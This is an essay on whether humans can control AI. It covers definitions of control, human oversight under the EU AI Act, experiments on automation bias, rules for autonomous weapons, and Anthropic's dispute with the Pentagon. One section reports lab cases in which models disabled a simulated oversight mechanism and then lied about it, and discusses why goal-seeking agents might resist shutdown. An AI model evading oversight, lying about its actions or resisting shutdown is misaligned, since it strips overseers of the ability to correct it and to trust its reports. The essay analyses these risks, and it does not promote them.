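# Can human control solve the problem of AI, if AI by its nature resists control?

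## What control over AI means, and why it might fail

The control problem in artificial intelligence (AI) is the question of whether people can get what they intend from machines that work partly on their own. Mathematicians raised it in the first decades of computing. Today it comes up in laws on human review of automated decisions, rules for weapons, proofs about how far programs can be checked, and campaigns to halt the most ambitious AI projects.

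There are two competing views of why AI is dangerous. One is that people use it badly: they rely on it too much, or accept its output when they have reason to doubt it, which psychologists call automation bias. On this view, the remedy is to keep a person in charge who checks the machine's work and can overrule or stop it. The other view is that advanced AI, or perhaps modern technology as such, is by nature beyond anyone's control. An attentive supervisor helps if the problem is inattention, but much less if the system acts faster than she can follow or finds ways around her, or if her employer cannot afford to let her stop it.

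### Models, agents, alignment and superintelligence

An AI model is a program that turns inputs, such as a question, into outputs, such as an answer. Developers make most current models by running an automatic process that adjusts the program using large amounts of data until it performs well. They do not write the rules by hand, so nobody has directly specified what the model will do in a new situation. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts through tools, whereas a plain chatbot only gives answers. If a user asks for help canceling a subscription, a chatbot drafts a letter, while an agent may log in, cancel the subscription and dispute the final bill.

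Alignment means making an AI system's goals and conduct match what people intend. It can fail even when the developers know exactly what they want. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned a wrong goal that fitted every training example.

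Superintelligence is AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. The term refers to ability, not motive, so a superintelligent system could in principle be well or badly aligned.

### Commanding a system and getting the outcome

Control is the hardest of these words to define. Bengio and colleagues treat it as command, the ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way, which includes adjusting or halting it. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) start instead from what people want, and consider someone in control if they can set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Outcomes that would happen anyway, such as the sunrise, do not count, and neither do outcomes achieved by luck, such as winning the lottery.

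In one of their running examples, the manager of a delivery firm gets the outcome she wants with very little command. Her drivers decide how to take a bend and how to unload, and the parcels still arrive on time. But she could also be fully obeyed and not get the outcome she wants. Suppose she tells a driver to save time by scanning each parcel at the right address and leaving it on the step without knocking. He does exactly that, and a passer-by steals the parcel. The same thing can happen with an AI agent that carries out a badly chosen instruction to the letter.

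Chin and colleagues list four requirements for control in their sense. First, a person must be able to set goals and change them later. Second, she needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, like the one a thermostat and boiler use to keep a room warm. Third, the system she uses needs what the cyberneticist Ross Ashby called requisite variety, meaning enough different responses, strong and quick enough, to handle changes in its surroundings. A boiler that copes with an ordinary winter may lack this in a blizzard, and a thermostat that takes one reading a year lacks it in any weather. Fourth, the goals of the parts must fit the goal of the whole where they meet. For example, a driver's wish to learn the guitar doesn't conflict with a delivery firm's goals, but a wish to own the parcels would.

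Control in this sense also depends on who holds it and at what level. A driver who skids loses control of the truck for a few seconds but may still reach the depot, and the firm keeps control of its deliveries throughout. People can also lose control without any machine gaining it. A court that receives more AI-generated fake evidence than it can examine has lost some control over its proceedings, even though no AI system runs the court.

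The social theorists Watson and Brezovec, whom Chin and colleagues discuss, hold that outsiders can only disturb a complex social system, never control it, and should aim for "attunement" instead. But attunement, as its advocates describe it, seems to consist of watching how a system behaves and shaping its conditions, which is most of what a manager does with her drivers. The disagreement therefore seems to be largely one of emphasis.

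A more serious worry is that this definition is too broad. By its standard, people have been losing control to software for a long time, as Chin and colleagues grant, and it covers both a misleading chatbot and the end of human government without helping readers judge which to fear. For the grave cases, Bengio and colleagues define a loss of control scenario more narrowly, as one in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Outcomes are still the better starting point for defining control, because a machine that obeys every order can leave people with something they never wanted. Control is therefore people's ability to get the outcomes they intend, which includes the ability to steer, correct and stop the systems they use.

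### Three readings of "by its nature"

The claim that AI resists control by its nature is ambiguous, and its defenders often have quite different things in mind.

Some people who say that AI by its nature resists control are making a claim about technology in general. Philosophers who follow Martin Heidegger deny the everyday view that technology is merely a means to ends people choose. A related thesis, called autonomous technology, is that technology develops by its own logic and human choice adapts to it. The essay *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem* draws a version of this thesis from the political theorist Langdon Winner. In this version, the interests of the people around a new technology may shape it, but once it matures, its consequences are only loosely connected to those origins. For example, military and bureaucratic institutions did much to shape the computer,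 but hippies who defined themselves against those institutions took it up. If this pattern is general, reforming the designers of a technology does not control its results. But this reading applies equally to cars, so by itself it gives no reason to think AI is harder to govern than cars have been.

Others have in mind machines that pursue goals. An agent will usually do worse at its goal if someone switches it off, so avoiding shutdown helps with almost any goal, whether or not a developer intended it. Corrigibility is the opposite disposition, to let people correct the system or shut it down. Bengio and colleagues report laboratory cases in which researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", and the models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about having done so. These cases show that the behaviour can occur, but the instruction was so extreme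 that they are a poor guide to ordinary use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the evidence so far as bearing on particular component capabilities, which falls short of showing that current systems could cause a full loss of control.

On the remaining reading, control fails because of competition and dependence, and the machine's goals hardly matter. Bengio and colleagues note that organisations deploying AI may face pressure to spend less on safeguards, such as limits on what a system can reach, when those safeguards are costly or slow to develop. Dependence then makes the choice hard to reverse. A firm that has built its operations around an expensive AI system may be unable to afford to change course even after the firm's own goals change. People can also become less able to work without AI. Chin and colleagues cite randomised trials by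 Liu and colleagues in which people practised with an AI assistant and then lost it without warning. Afterwards they solved 57% of fraction problems, compared with 73% for people who had never had the assistant. The trials measured a short-run effect on small exercises, so they illustrate how dependence can develop but do not show that whole institutions will become dependent in the same way.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* defines loss of control to include both people passively ceding control and AI systems actively undermining it. These problems call for different remedies. A perfectly obedient AI would not resist being shut down, but competition could still push people to cede control to it. A single worldwide developer would not face that competition, but its agents might still resist shutdown if staying on helped them achieve their goals.

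### Wiener on machines faster than their operators

An early warning came from Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) disputed the argument that a machine must always stay open to human interference because nothing comes out of it that people did not put in. His counterexample was a checkers program that went back over past games to revise the weights it gave to different features of a position. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, it could beat the person who had programmed it.

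Wiener granted that people may, in principle, eventually understand any machine they build, but he worried that they might not understand it in time. If the machine finishes its task before its operators have worked out what it is doing, their criticism comes too late to matter, much as a driver may hit a wall before he has time to react to what he sees.

An off-switch doesn't settle the matter either, because the operators must know when to use it. Wiener compared them to a patient with ataxia, who may have healthy muscles but cannot stand because he gets no signals about his body's position. He imagined a factory owner who programs his bottle factory for maximum productivity and goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener concluded that if people cannot interfere effectively once a machine has started,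 they had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want.

Wiener's main argument applies even to a machine that always obeys, like the bottle factory, if the machine is fast and its purpose is badly chosen. This makes it stronger than an argument that depends on machines rebelling. He came closer to the worry about goal-seeking machines when he compared them to slaves. An owner wants a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, he wrote, but complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. This analogy is weaker than his main argument because a slave has interests of his own before anyone gives him an order, and people dispute whether machines acquire anything equivalent.

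The argument from speed has two limits. It describes a failure in practice, which operators can sometimes fix by slowing the machine or pausing between stages of its work. It also takes the designer's point of view, as *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem* points out in discussing Wiener's fables. The lesson of the fables is to be careful what one wishes for, which is of little use to people who had no part in deciding what the machine should do.

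### Four claims about failure

Someone who says that people cannot control AI may be making any of these claims:

- Nobody can guarantee control.
- Control is impossible once the gap in ability between people and machines grows large enough.
- Control is possible, but too costly under competition.
- Control is possible, but should not be the aim.

The lack of a guarantee is the easiest point to establish, but it proves the least. Chin and colleagues argue that nobody has absolute control over anything, because any goal may fail, any control loop may break down, no system can answer every possible disturbance, and whoever delegates gives some power away. These limits apply to a delivery firm as much as to a superintelligence. They become alarming if we add the premise that a single failure could be beyond repair.

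The claim that control is impossible beyond some gap in ability is much stronger than the claim that control cannot be guaranteed. Ashby's law suggests how the stronger claim might be true. If the machine is the disturbance to be controlled, and it can act in ways its overseers have no response to, they will fail however hard they try. But managers already use incentives and constraints, with little detailed supervision, to get good work from specialists whose work they could not do themselves. It is an open question whether such methods could control a system far more capable than everyone who designs the incentives.

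Public debate often treats these two claims as one. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used a set of language models to extract and paraphrase chains of reasoning from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. In their paraphrase, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy concludes that controlling superintelligence is effectively unsolvable in the long run and that permanent safety is impossible to guarantee. Several of his premises, such as that formal verification never reaches complete certainty, support only the claim that safety cannot be guaranteed. The AI researcher Yann LeCun concludes that people can manage the risks through gradual development and countermeasures, which could be true even if safety cannot be guaranteed.

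The two men do disagree about substance. Koçak and colleagues trace their disagreement to forecasts and beliefs about causes, such as how fast AI capability will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. More broadly, when the researchers paired optimistic with pessimistic conclusions about existential risk, their method classed 82% of the pairs as contradictory. Confusion between claims therefore explains only part of the dispute.

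The claim about cost is more about circumstances than machines. The same system might be controllable in a market where every firm must pay for safeguards, but uncontrollable in practice where firms that pay for them lose their customers. A law or treaty that changed the incentives could make this claim false, but it could make a claim of impossibility false only by stopping people from building the machine.

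Whether people should aim to control AI at all is a question of value. According to Chin and colleagues, Nyholm observed that self-control is usually good but control over others, as in slavery, is not, so some forms of control over AI might be wrong. Vacek answered that limited yet considerable control is desirable. A person may also doubt that control should be the aim because they believe machines will come to decide some matters better than people do. For either reason, someone confident that people could keep control might still think they ought to give some of it up.

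## Human review under the EU AI Act: how far over-trust explains the problem

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that employers, schools, lenders and police forces use to make decisions about people. It names automation bias as something overseers should guard against.

The over-trust diagnosis is most convincing where the reviewer could have caught the error because she had the case in front of her, time to read it and the authority to refuse, but accepted the machine's answer anyway. Better machines may make this worse, because when software is right 99 times out of 100, its user finds 99 times that checking was unnecessary. Researchers on human error call it an irony of automation that people pay less attention to automation as it improves and become less able to take over when it fails. If that is right, over-trust will grow as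 AI improves, even if no AI system ever resists its users.

### What Article 14 requires

The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the current text, requires high-risk systems to have a design that lets people oversee them effectively while they are in use. Take a firm that uses software to rank job applicants. The recruiter who oversees the software must be in a position to:

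- understand what it can and cannot do, and watch for faults;
- stay aware that people tend to rely on such rankings automatically or too much;
- interpret a ranking correctly;
- override or reverse a ranking, or decide not to use the software at all;
- halt it safely, with a stop button or something similar.

These are abilities, and *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) points out that the article requires a human who can override the system, not just one who is present. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system, must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For systems that identify people remotely from their bodies, for instance by picking a face out of a crowd, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this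 for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

The provision on automation bias is weaker than it first looks, because it concerns awareness. A recruiter may know that people rely too much on rankings and still rely too much on the one in front of her. The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* also finds that the Act focuses on providers, the companies that supply the systems, and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. An employer who expects a recruiter to clear 400 applications in a morning may cause more over-reliance than anything in the software.

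Article 14 does not yet bind anyone. The AI Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, moved the starting date for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, credit and law enforcement from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For high-risk AI inside products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. There is therefore no record of compliance to examine, so evidence on whether such oversight works has to come mostly from experiments.

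### Experiments on over-trust

In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues had 106 Volvo employees supervise, from the driver's seat, a car that drove itself behind another car on a test track. After 30 minutes the car in front swerved, revealing a dummy car or a full garbage bag in the lane about three seconds ahead. The car then braked by itself for 30 of the drivers. Of the other 76, whose cars did not brake, 21 (28%) hit the object while looking at it.

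The researchers had tried to prevent this. Warnings kept the drivers' eyes on the road, and some drivers also had to keep their hands on the wheel. Sixty of the 76 had been told in training that the car did not detect objects in its path. Crash rates did not differ significantly between the groups. The drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car at 6.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.8 for those who did not, and several said they had expected the car to act.

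This is a very clear case of over-trust, and it is a problem for a law that relies on awareness. But the setting was artificial. Test leaders sat in the car, there was no other traffic, and some of the drivers who crashed said that hitting the target probably wouldn't have been dangerous. No group drove the course by hand, so it is unclear how many of the 21 would have crashed in an ordinary car.

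In more recent work from the Wharton School, *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) ran three experiments on chatbot use with 1,372 people, most of whom took part online. Participants answered puzzles that tempt people into a wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people think of 10 cents for the ball, but the right answer is 5. Some participants could consult a chatbot, which had hidden instructions to give right answers to some puzzles, chosen at random, and confident wrong answers to the others.

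In the first experiment, which had 359 participants, people without the chatbot got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with access got 71.0% right when the chatbot had the correct answer and 31.5% when it had the wrong one. They consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles, and when they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed its answer about 80% of the time. They were also more confident than people working alone, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt the AI's judgement as their own with little scrutiny. They contrast it with deliberately handing over a limited task, as people do with a calculator.

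The 80% figure overstates the harm, because many participants who followed the chatbot's wrong answers would have made the same mistakes alone. They chose when to open the chatbot, perhaps mostly when they were stuck, and its wrong answers were the ones that tempt people anyway. The fall from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm, and it is still large. The data also don't establish "surrender", since someone who checks the chatbot's reasoning carefully but misses the flaw submits the same wrong answer as someone who never checks.

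### Professionals, and the opposite mistake

People may be more careful when doing their own jobs than when taking part in a study. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine of the studies it collected and none in four others. Five of the nine used online crowd workers, who had no stake in the task and often had a reason to hurry. All four studies without the bias used experts on tasks that resembled their real work.

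Experts can over-trust AI too. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* cites an experiment by Wang and colleagues in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. Because this figure is a share of errors, it doesn't show how often the clinicians erred or whether they would have done better without the AI.

People can also trust a machine too little. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks and tended to occur where the AI alone outperformed the people. Over-trust cannot explain that pattern. If a reviewer can only accept or override the machine's answers,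 and the pair does worse than the machine alone, she must have overridden more right answers than wrong ones and would have done better by trusting it more.

The experiments in that analysis predate current systems, but the Wharton results show something similar. Anyone who always asked the chatbot and copied its answer would have scored 100% on the puzzles where it was right. Participants scored 71%, largely because they often didn't ask. Right and wrong advice were roughly equally common, so people with the chatbot averaged about 51% overall, slightly better than the 46% they managed alone. A general warning to be suspicious of AI could therefore make results worse. Reviewers need to be able to tell which answers are wrong, and explaining the problem as over-trust assumes they can.

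### What a nominal reviewer does to approval and blame

If people are poor at oversight, a rule that requires it may do harm. The policy scholar Ben Green made this argument in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), after surveying 41 such policies. He wrote that the evidence suggests people cannot perform the oversight these policies expect. The policies therefore legitimise faulty or controversial algorithms, since an agency can answer its critics by pointing to the person who has the final say. Green wanted agencies first to justify using an algorithm at all, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and then to submit that justification to public review.

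His argument has less force against the AI Act than against a law that relies on oversight alone, because the Act has other requirements and Article 14 is aimed particularly at the risks that remain once a provider has met them. But his argument does apply to a firm that buys a poor ranking tool and defends the purchase by saying that a recruiter always decides.

The recruiter in that firm may also take the blame if the system fails. The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a column from the Financial Times, cites the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's term for this, the "moral crumple zone". Elish wrote in 2019 that a person inside a complex automated system may absorb the moral and legal blame when the whole system fails, just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* argues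 that anyone assigning blame should consider what the driver was able to do, because a driver who has been supervising for a long time needs time to grasp what is happening, and a sudden failure may not allow it.

Article 14's wording on automation bias could help an employer blame a recruiter for a bad decision. Once the provider has warned her that people over-rely on the system's rankings, her employer can say she failed to heed the warning. Philosophers who write about weapons set a higher standard for human control, under which a system must respond to human reasons and someone who understood it must be answerable for what it did. Review by a recruiter who has been warned about over-reliance but has a queue of applications to get through may not meet that standard.

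### Training, friction and audits

Training is the obvious remedy, but the results on Volvo's track were disappointing. Aviation is more encouraging. The Straits Times column reports that airlines have learned to train pilots in how each mode of automation works and fails, and to have them fly by hand now and then to keep their skills, though it gives no figures for the effect. Pilots also practise taking over, whereas Volvo's drivers had mainly heard and read about it, which might explain some of the difference.

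Another approach is friction, which means designing a system to slow people down before they accept an answer. For recruitment software, *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) suggests asking whether the system offers several alternatives rather than a single prediction, and whether more than one person reviews each case. These are sensible questions for a buyer, but they are not evidence that the measures work. Where the friction falls also matters. Bengio and colleagues describe a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. A form that requires a written justification when a recruiter disagrees with the ranking, but not when she agrees, will therefore tend to increase over-reliance.

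A second reviewer helps if the two reviewers make different mistakes. If each independently misses half of the errors, together they miss a quarter. But if both see the same persuasive ranking first, they will probably miss many of the same errors.

The best evidence that over-trust can be reduced comes from Shaw and Nave's third experiment, with 450 people. Some of them earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned at once whether they had been right. They rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% in the control group, but they still accepted more than half of the wrong answers when they consulted the chatbot. This method is also hard to use at work, because immediate feedback requires someone to know the right answer already, and the firm would then hardly need a reviewer.

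An audit could get around this by slipping cases with known answers into the reviewer's queue and counting how many errors she catches. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes tests ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments that measure whether oversight is effective. A checklist would show that the recruiter has a stop button and has done her training, but it would take an experiment to show whether she catches any errors. An audit could stop a firm from claiming a safeguard it doesn't have, though it wouldn't itself improve her judgement.

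### When the reviewer cannot read enough

Suppose all of these remedies worked perfectly. A large job platform uses software that screens 100,000 applications a day and makes errors on 2% of them, or 2,000. One reviewer can read 1,000 of the applications. If she picks them at random, she will see about 20 of the errors. She doesn't over-trust the software, so she catches all 20, but the other 1,980 or so go uncorrected.

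Now suppose that she over-trusts the software and accepts four out of five of the wrong decisions she sees, roughly as Shaw and Nave's participants did when they consulted the chatbot. She would catch 4 of the 20 wrong decisions she sees each day. Eliminating her over-trust would let her catch the other 16, out of 2,000 errors a day. The rest of the shortfall comes from her limited capacity to review decisions.

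Even 1,000 applications is generous, because it leaves her less than 29 seconds for each in an eight-hour shift. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, people without the chatbot solved 32.6% of the puzzles when they had 30 seconds for each, compared with 46.9% when they had no limit.

Better targeting would help. If half of the cases the software flagged for her were errors, she would catch 500. But she can't catch more than 1,000 errors by reading 1,000 cases, so at least half of the day's errors would get through however good the flags were. She would also never see errors the software made with high confidence, because it flags only low-confidence cases.

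The platform could hire 100 reviewers to read everything. Nothing about AI prevents this, but it might cost more than the software saves, and a rival with one reviewer could then charge employers less. Article 14 requires effective oversight in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, but it sets no minimum share of decisions that a person must read. A regulator could reasonably decide that reading one application in a hundred is not effective oversight, and if every platform had to hire more reviewers, the rival would lose its price advantage.

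Reading a sample can still help a reviewer estimate how often the software errs and find out why. Twenty errors in 1,000 applications suggest that the true error rate is probably between 1% and 3%. If most of the 20 have a common cause, such as software that misreads foreign diplomas, a single repair could prevent hundreds of errors a day. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a human "in the loop", who approves each decision, from one "on the loop", who monitors and steps in on exceptions, and one "over the loop", who sets objectives and reviews overall performance. At this volume, a single reviewer cannot do the first job, but she may do the last one well. If she has the authority to stop the system, that gives her real control over it. But it does little for applicants the software has already wrongly rejected, unless the platform reopens their cases.

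### When the reviewer cannot judge the work

The reviewer in the job platform example recognises an error when she reads one, but not every reviewer can. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) treats pathologists' expertise in examining tissue as a precondition of meaningful oversight, and argues that institutions must maintain it even as AI handles more of the cases. If a hospital let this expertise fade, its doctors could still sign every report but no longer be able to check it properly.

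Suppose a reviewer receives 1,000 reports, of which 20 are wrong, and lacks the expertise to tell which. She has had excellent training on automation bias, so she makes a point of rejecting some, but her choice is in effect random. If she rejects 100, she removes about 2 wrong reports and 98 sound ones. Her distrust has reduced the number of reports that get through, but about 2% of them are still wrong.

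This case may become more common as firms use agents. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* observes that existing models of oversight are based on a classifier, which sorts cases and passes its output to a human. An agent that rewrites a company's accounting software may take hundreds of steps, and the manager who approves the result may see only a summary she cannot check.

The manager can sometimes check the new software by running it on last year's accounts, where she knows the right totals, or by keeping the old version running alongside it for a month. She might also use another AI system as a checker, although whether a weaker AI can supervise a stronger one is an open research problem. These methods replace a judgement she cannot make with one she can. They work less well when nobody knows the right answer in advance, or when the error shows only after it has done damage.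 Without a usable test, she will approve the same mistakes whether or not she trusts the agent.

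## Weapons under meaningful human control

A manager who approves software she cannot check is only nominally in charge. Since 2013, campaigners, diplomats and philosophers have argued over what a person would need, besides the power to approve, to control a weapon that finds its own targets. Many of them call this kind of control "meaningful human control".

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. Its operator may therefore not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out. A drone that a pilot steers and fires remotely is not autonomous, and some autonomous weapons use no AI.

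### Why campaigners added "meaningful"

Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons law, coined the phrase "meaningful human control" in response to its own government. A minister had told the House of Lords that the operation of weapons would always be under human control, but the Ministry of Defence's doctrine held that an unmanned aircraft could one day legally fire on the basis of its own sensors, without human approval. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) observed that someone always sets some limits on a weapon's mission, so a promise of "human control" rules out very little. The group wanted the operator to know about the target area, the reason for suggesting each target and the likely effects of the attack. It also wanted a person to start the attack by a positive act, and those who assess and carry it out to be accountable for the result.

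Article 36 wanted meaningful human control over *individual attacks*, but many who adopted the phrase dropped those words. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), warns that control over weapon systems, over their critical functions and over individual attacks are different demands. A navy might control its missiles well as a system, through testing and rules on who may switch them on, without anyone assessing individual strikes.

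The word "attack" can also be interpreted broadly. The law of war requires the people who plan or decide on an attack to verify the target, weigh the harm to civilians and call the attack off if circumstances change. Article 36 (2016) feared that autonomous weapons would encourage armies to count ever larger operations as one attack. If a week of strikes across a province counted as a single attack, a commander could approve them all at once, based on a broad forecast, and nobody would have to judge each strike individually.

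### The UN talks at the end of 2026

Article 36 took the phrase "meaningful human control" to Geneva in November 2013, in its *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)*. The convention, adopted in 1980, restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so a single state can block a new rule.

In 2023 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) told a group of government experts to draft elements of an instrument on autonomous weapons, without deciding whether it would be binding. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that 42 countries called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations in September 2025. A year later 76 states supported moving to negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots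 ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

In the text the experts finished in September 2026, states accept that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment. But Human Rights Watch reports that Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes, and that the references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability were removed. Article 36 had listed predictable, reliable and transparent technology first among the elements of meaningful control. The final text keeps the principle of human control but lacks much of what would let an outsider check whether a weapon satisfies it.

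A conference that ended early on 21 November 2026 had to decide what to do with the text. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, drawing on Reuters, reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. The compromise gives the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding treaty was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The Red Cross called the outcome a missed opportunity, since 163 states had backed a call for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee a month earlier. The year therefore ends without a treaty on autonomous weapons, although the existing law of war applies to them.

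### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

A US Defense Department directive, first issued in 2012, uses its own wording, requiring that autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban such weapons.

A commander may judge that conditions suit a weapon, release it well before the strike, and have no way to change anything afterwards. She has exercised judgment, but whether she still has control depends on how the weapon behaves after release. The word "appropriate" also lets the required level of judgment vary, so in some circumstances it may be very low.

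Article 36 preferred "meaningful" partly because it expresses a general principle, whereas "appropriate" depends on context. But the group conceded that both words are vague until defined. The American wording also has an advantage, because its demand for judgment at least covers a soldier who has perfect control of a missile but fires it without thinking.

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, tried to supply the missing definition. They began with the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of when people are responsible for their actions. In their theory, a responsible person acts through a process that responds to reasons and is her own. A man whose phobia keeps him indoors while a stranger needs help outside may see the reason to go out but cannot act on it. Someone who has been brainwashed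 may respond to reasons, but they are another person's.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon as part of the process through which people act, and adapt both requirements to it.

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant human reasons, and to the facts that bear on them.
- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do, and also understands that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects.

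Tracking depends on what the system would do in different circumstances. If children were at the target, the system would detect them and the attack would stop. If there were none, it would not report any. A run of correct answers does not prove that a system would behave this way. The paper describes an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without error, but did so by detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf photographs, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

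Under tracing, the control needed for responsibility can come before the act. A drunk driver may be unable to control her car when it crashes, but she is responsible because she chose to drink knowing that she would drive.

Suppose a commander sends a drone to destroy army trucks on a road at night. The drone recognises trucks by their size and heat, so it cannot tell a truck from a bus. She knows this from the test results and accepts that she would have to answer for a mistake. She wants to spare buses, but she expects none that night. A bus comes and the drone destroys it.

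The attack meets the tracing condition because the commander understood the weapon and knew she would be responsible for it, but it fails the tracking condition because her reason for sparing buses had no effect on what the drone did. Tracking would have failed even if the road had stayed empty, since the drone would have hit any bus that came.

Suppose she now has a drone that reliably spares buses. She has never seen its test results and assumes it can recognise any civilian vehicle. The programmers know its limits but consider its use the army's responsibility. Only trucks and buses travel on this road, so the drone does what she wants and the tracking condition holds. The tracing condition fails because nobody both understands the drone and accepts responsibility for it, so nobody is well placed to object if the army next sends it to a road full of tractors.

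On this account, meaningful human control would not by itself protect civilians, which is uncomfortable for campaigners. If the first commander had not cared about buses, her drone would have acted in line with her reasons, and the attack could have been under meaningful human control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this, and regard control as necessary but not sufficient for the good use of a weapon. When someone deliberately carries out an unlawful attack, a court can at least identify the culprit.

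### Approving every strike, or none

A person can approve every strike and still lack control. Suppose software sends an officer 60 proposed targets an hour, each a box on a map with a confidence score. She has a minute for each and may refuse any of them. But if she doesn't know why the software chose a house or who is inside, her wish to spare civilians cannot guide her choice. Article 36 argued in 2016 that pressing a "fire" button on a computer's cue, without awareness, is not human control in any substantive sense. Correcting her automation bias would not help much, because she would still lack the information she needs to judge each target.

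Conversely, a weapon may be under control even when nobody approves its shots. A ship's anti-missile gun has to fire before a sailor could assess the target. Its firing can still reflect the crew's reasons if they know what triggers it, switch it on only when they expect an attack, and check that no friendly aircraft is near. Even the campaign group Article 36 acknowledged in 2013 that armies already use such weapons, and that the case for their legality depends on the operator understanding the sensor and controlling where and for how long it runs.

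Scholars dispute how far this reasoning extends. The legal scholar Mark Roorda argued that nobody needs to take part at the moment of attack if commanders have followed a proper targeting procedure such as NATO's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that people can exercise control in advance, but doubt that existing procedures are enough. A general's signature on a form is weak evidence that she was able to judge everything she would have to consider before deploying an autonomous drone. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite a list of these considerations by the former war crimes prosecutor Dan Saxon, including whether the drone can comply with the law in that place, whether her staff could deactivate it at once and whether the enemy could take it over.

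Others, including the philosopher Peter Asaro, insist that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. This seems too strict as a definition of control, since it would exclude the ship's gun. But such a rule has a practical advantage, because an inspector can find out whether someone made a decision much more easily than whether a drone would have avoided hitting a bus.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

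Tracking does not specify whether a system should follow the reasons of its operator, its designer or lawmakers. In 2026 a version of this question reached the American courts. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, already supplied the US military. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted AI contractors to accept "all lawful uses" of their models. Anthropic refused to allow its models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. According to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), it argued that current models are not reliable enough to select and engage targets without human involvement. That argument could stop applying if the models improved.

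In March the government declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, which allowed it to bar defence contractors from using the company's models. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that a California court struck down one designation in August, partly as unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public statements. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one.

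MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote for the majority that Anthropic could enforce its restrictions through training, so the department reasonably feared that a critical system might "fail to engage". Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress meant the law for threats such as foreign sabotage, not for an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products.

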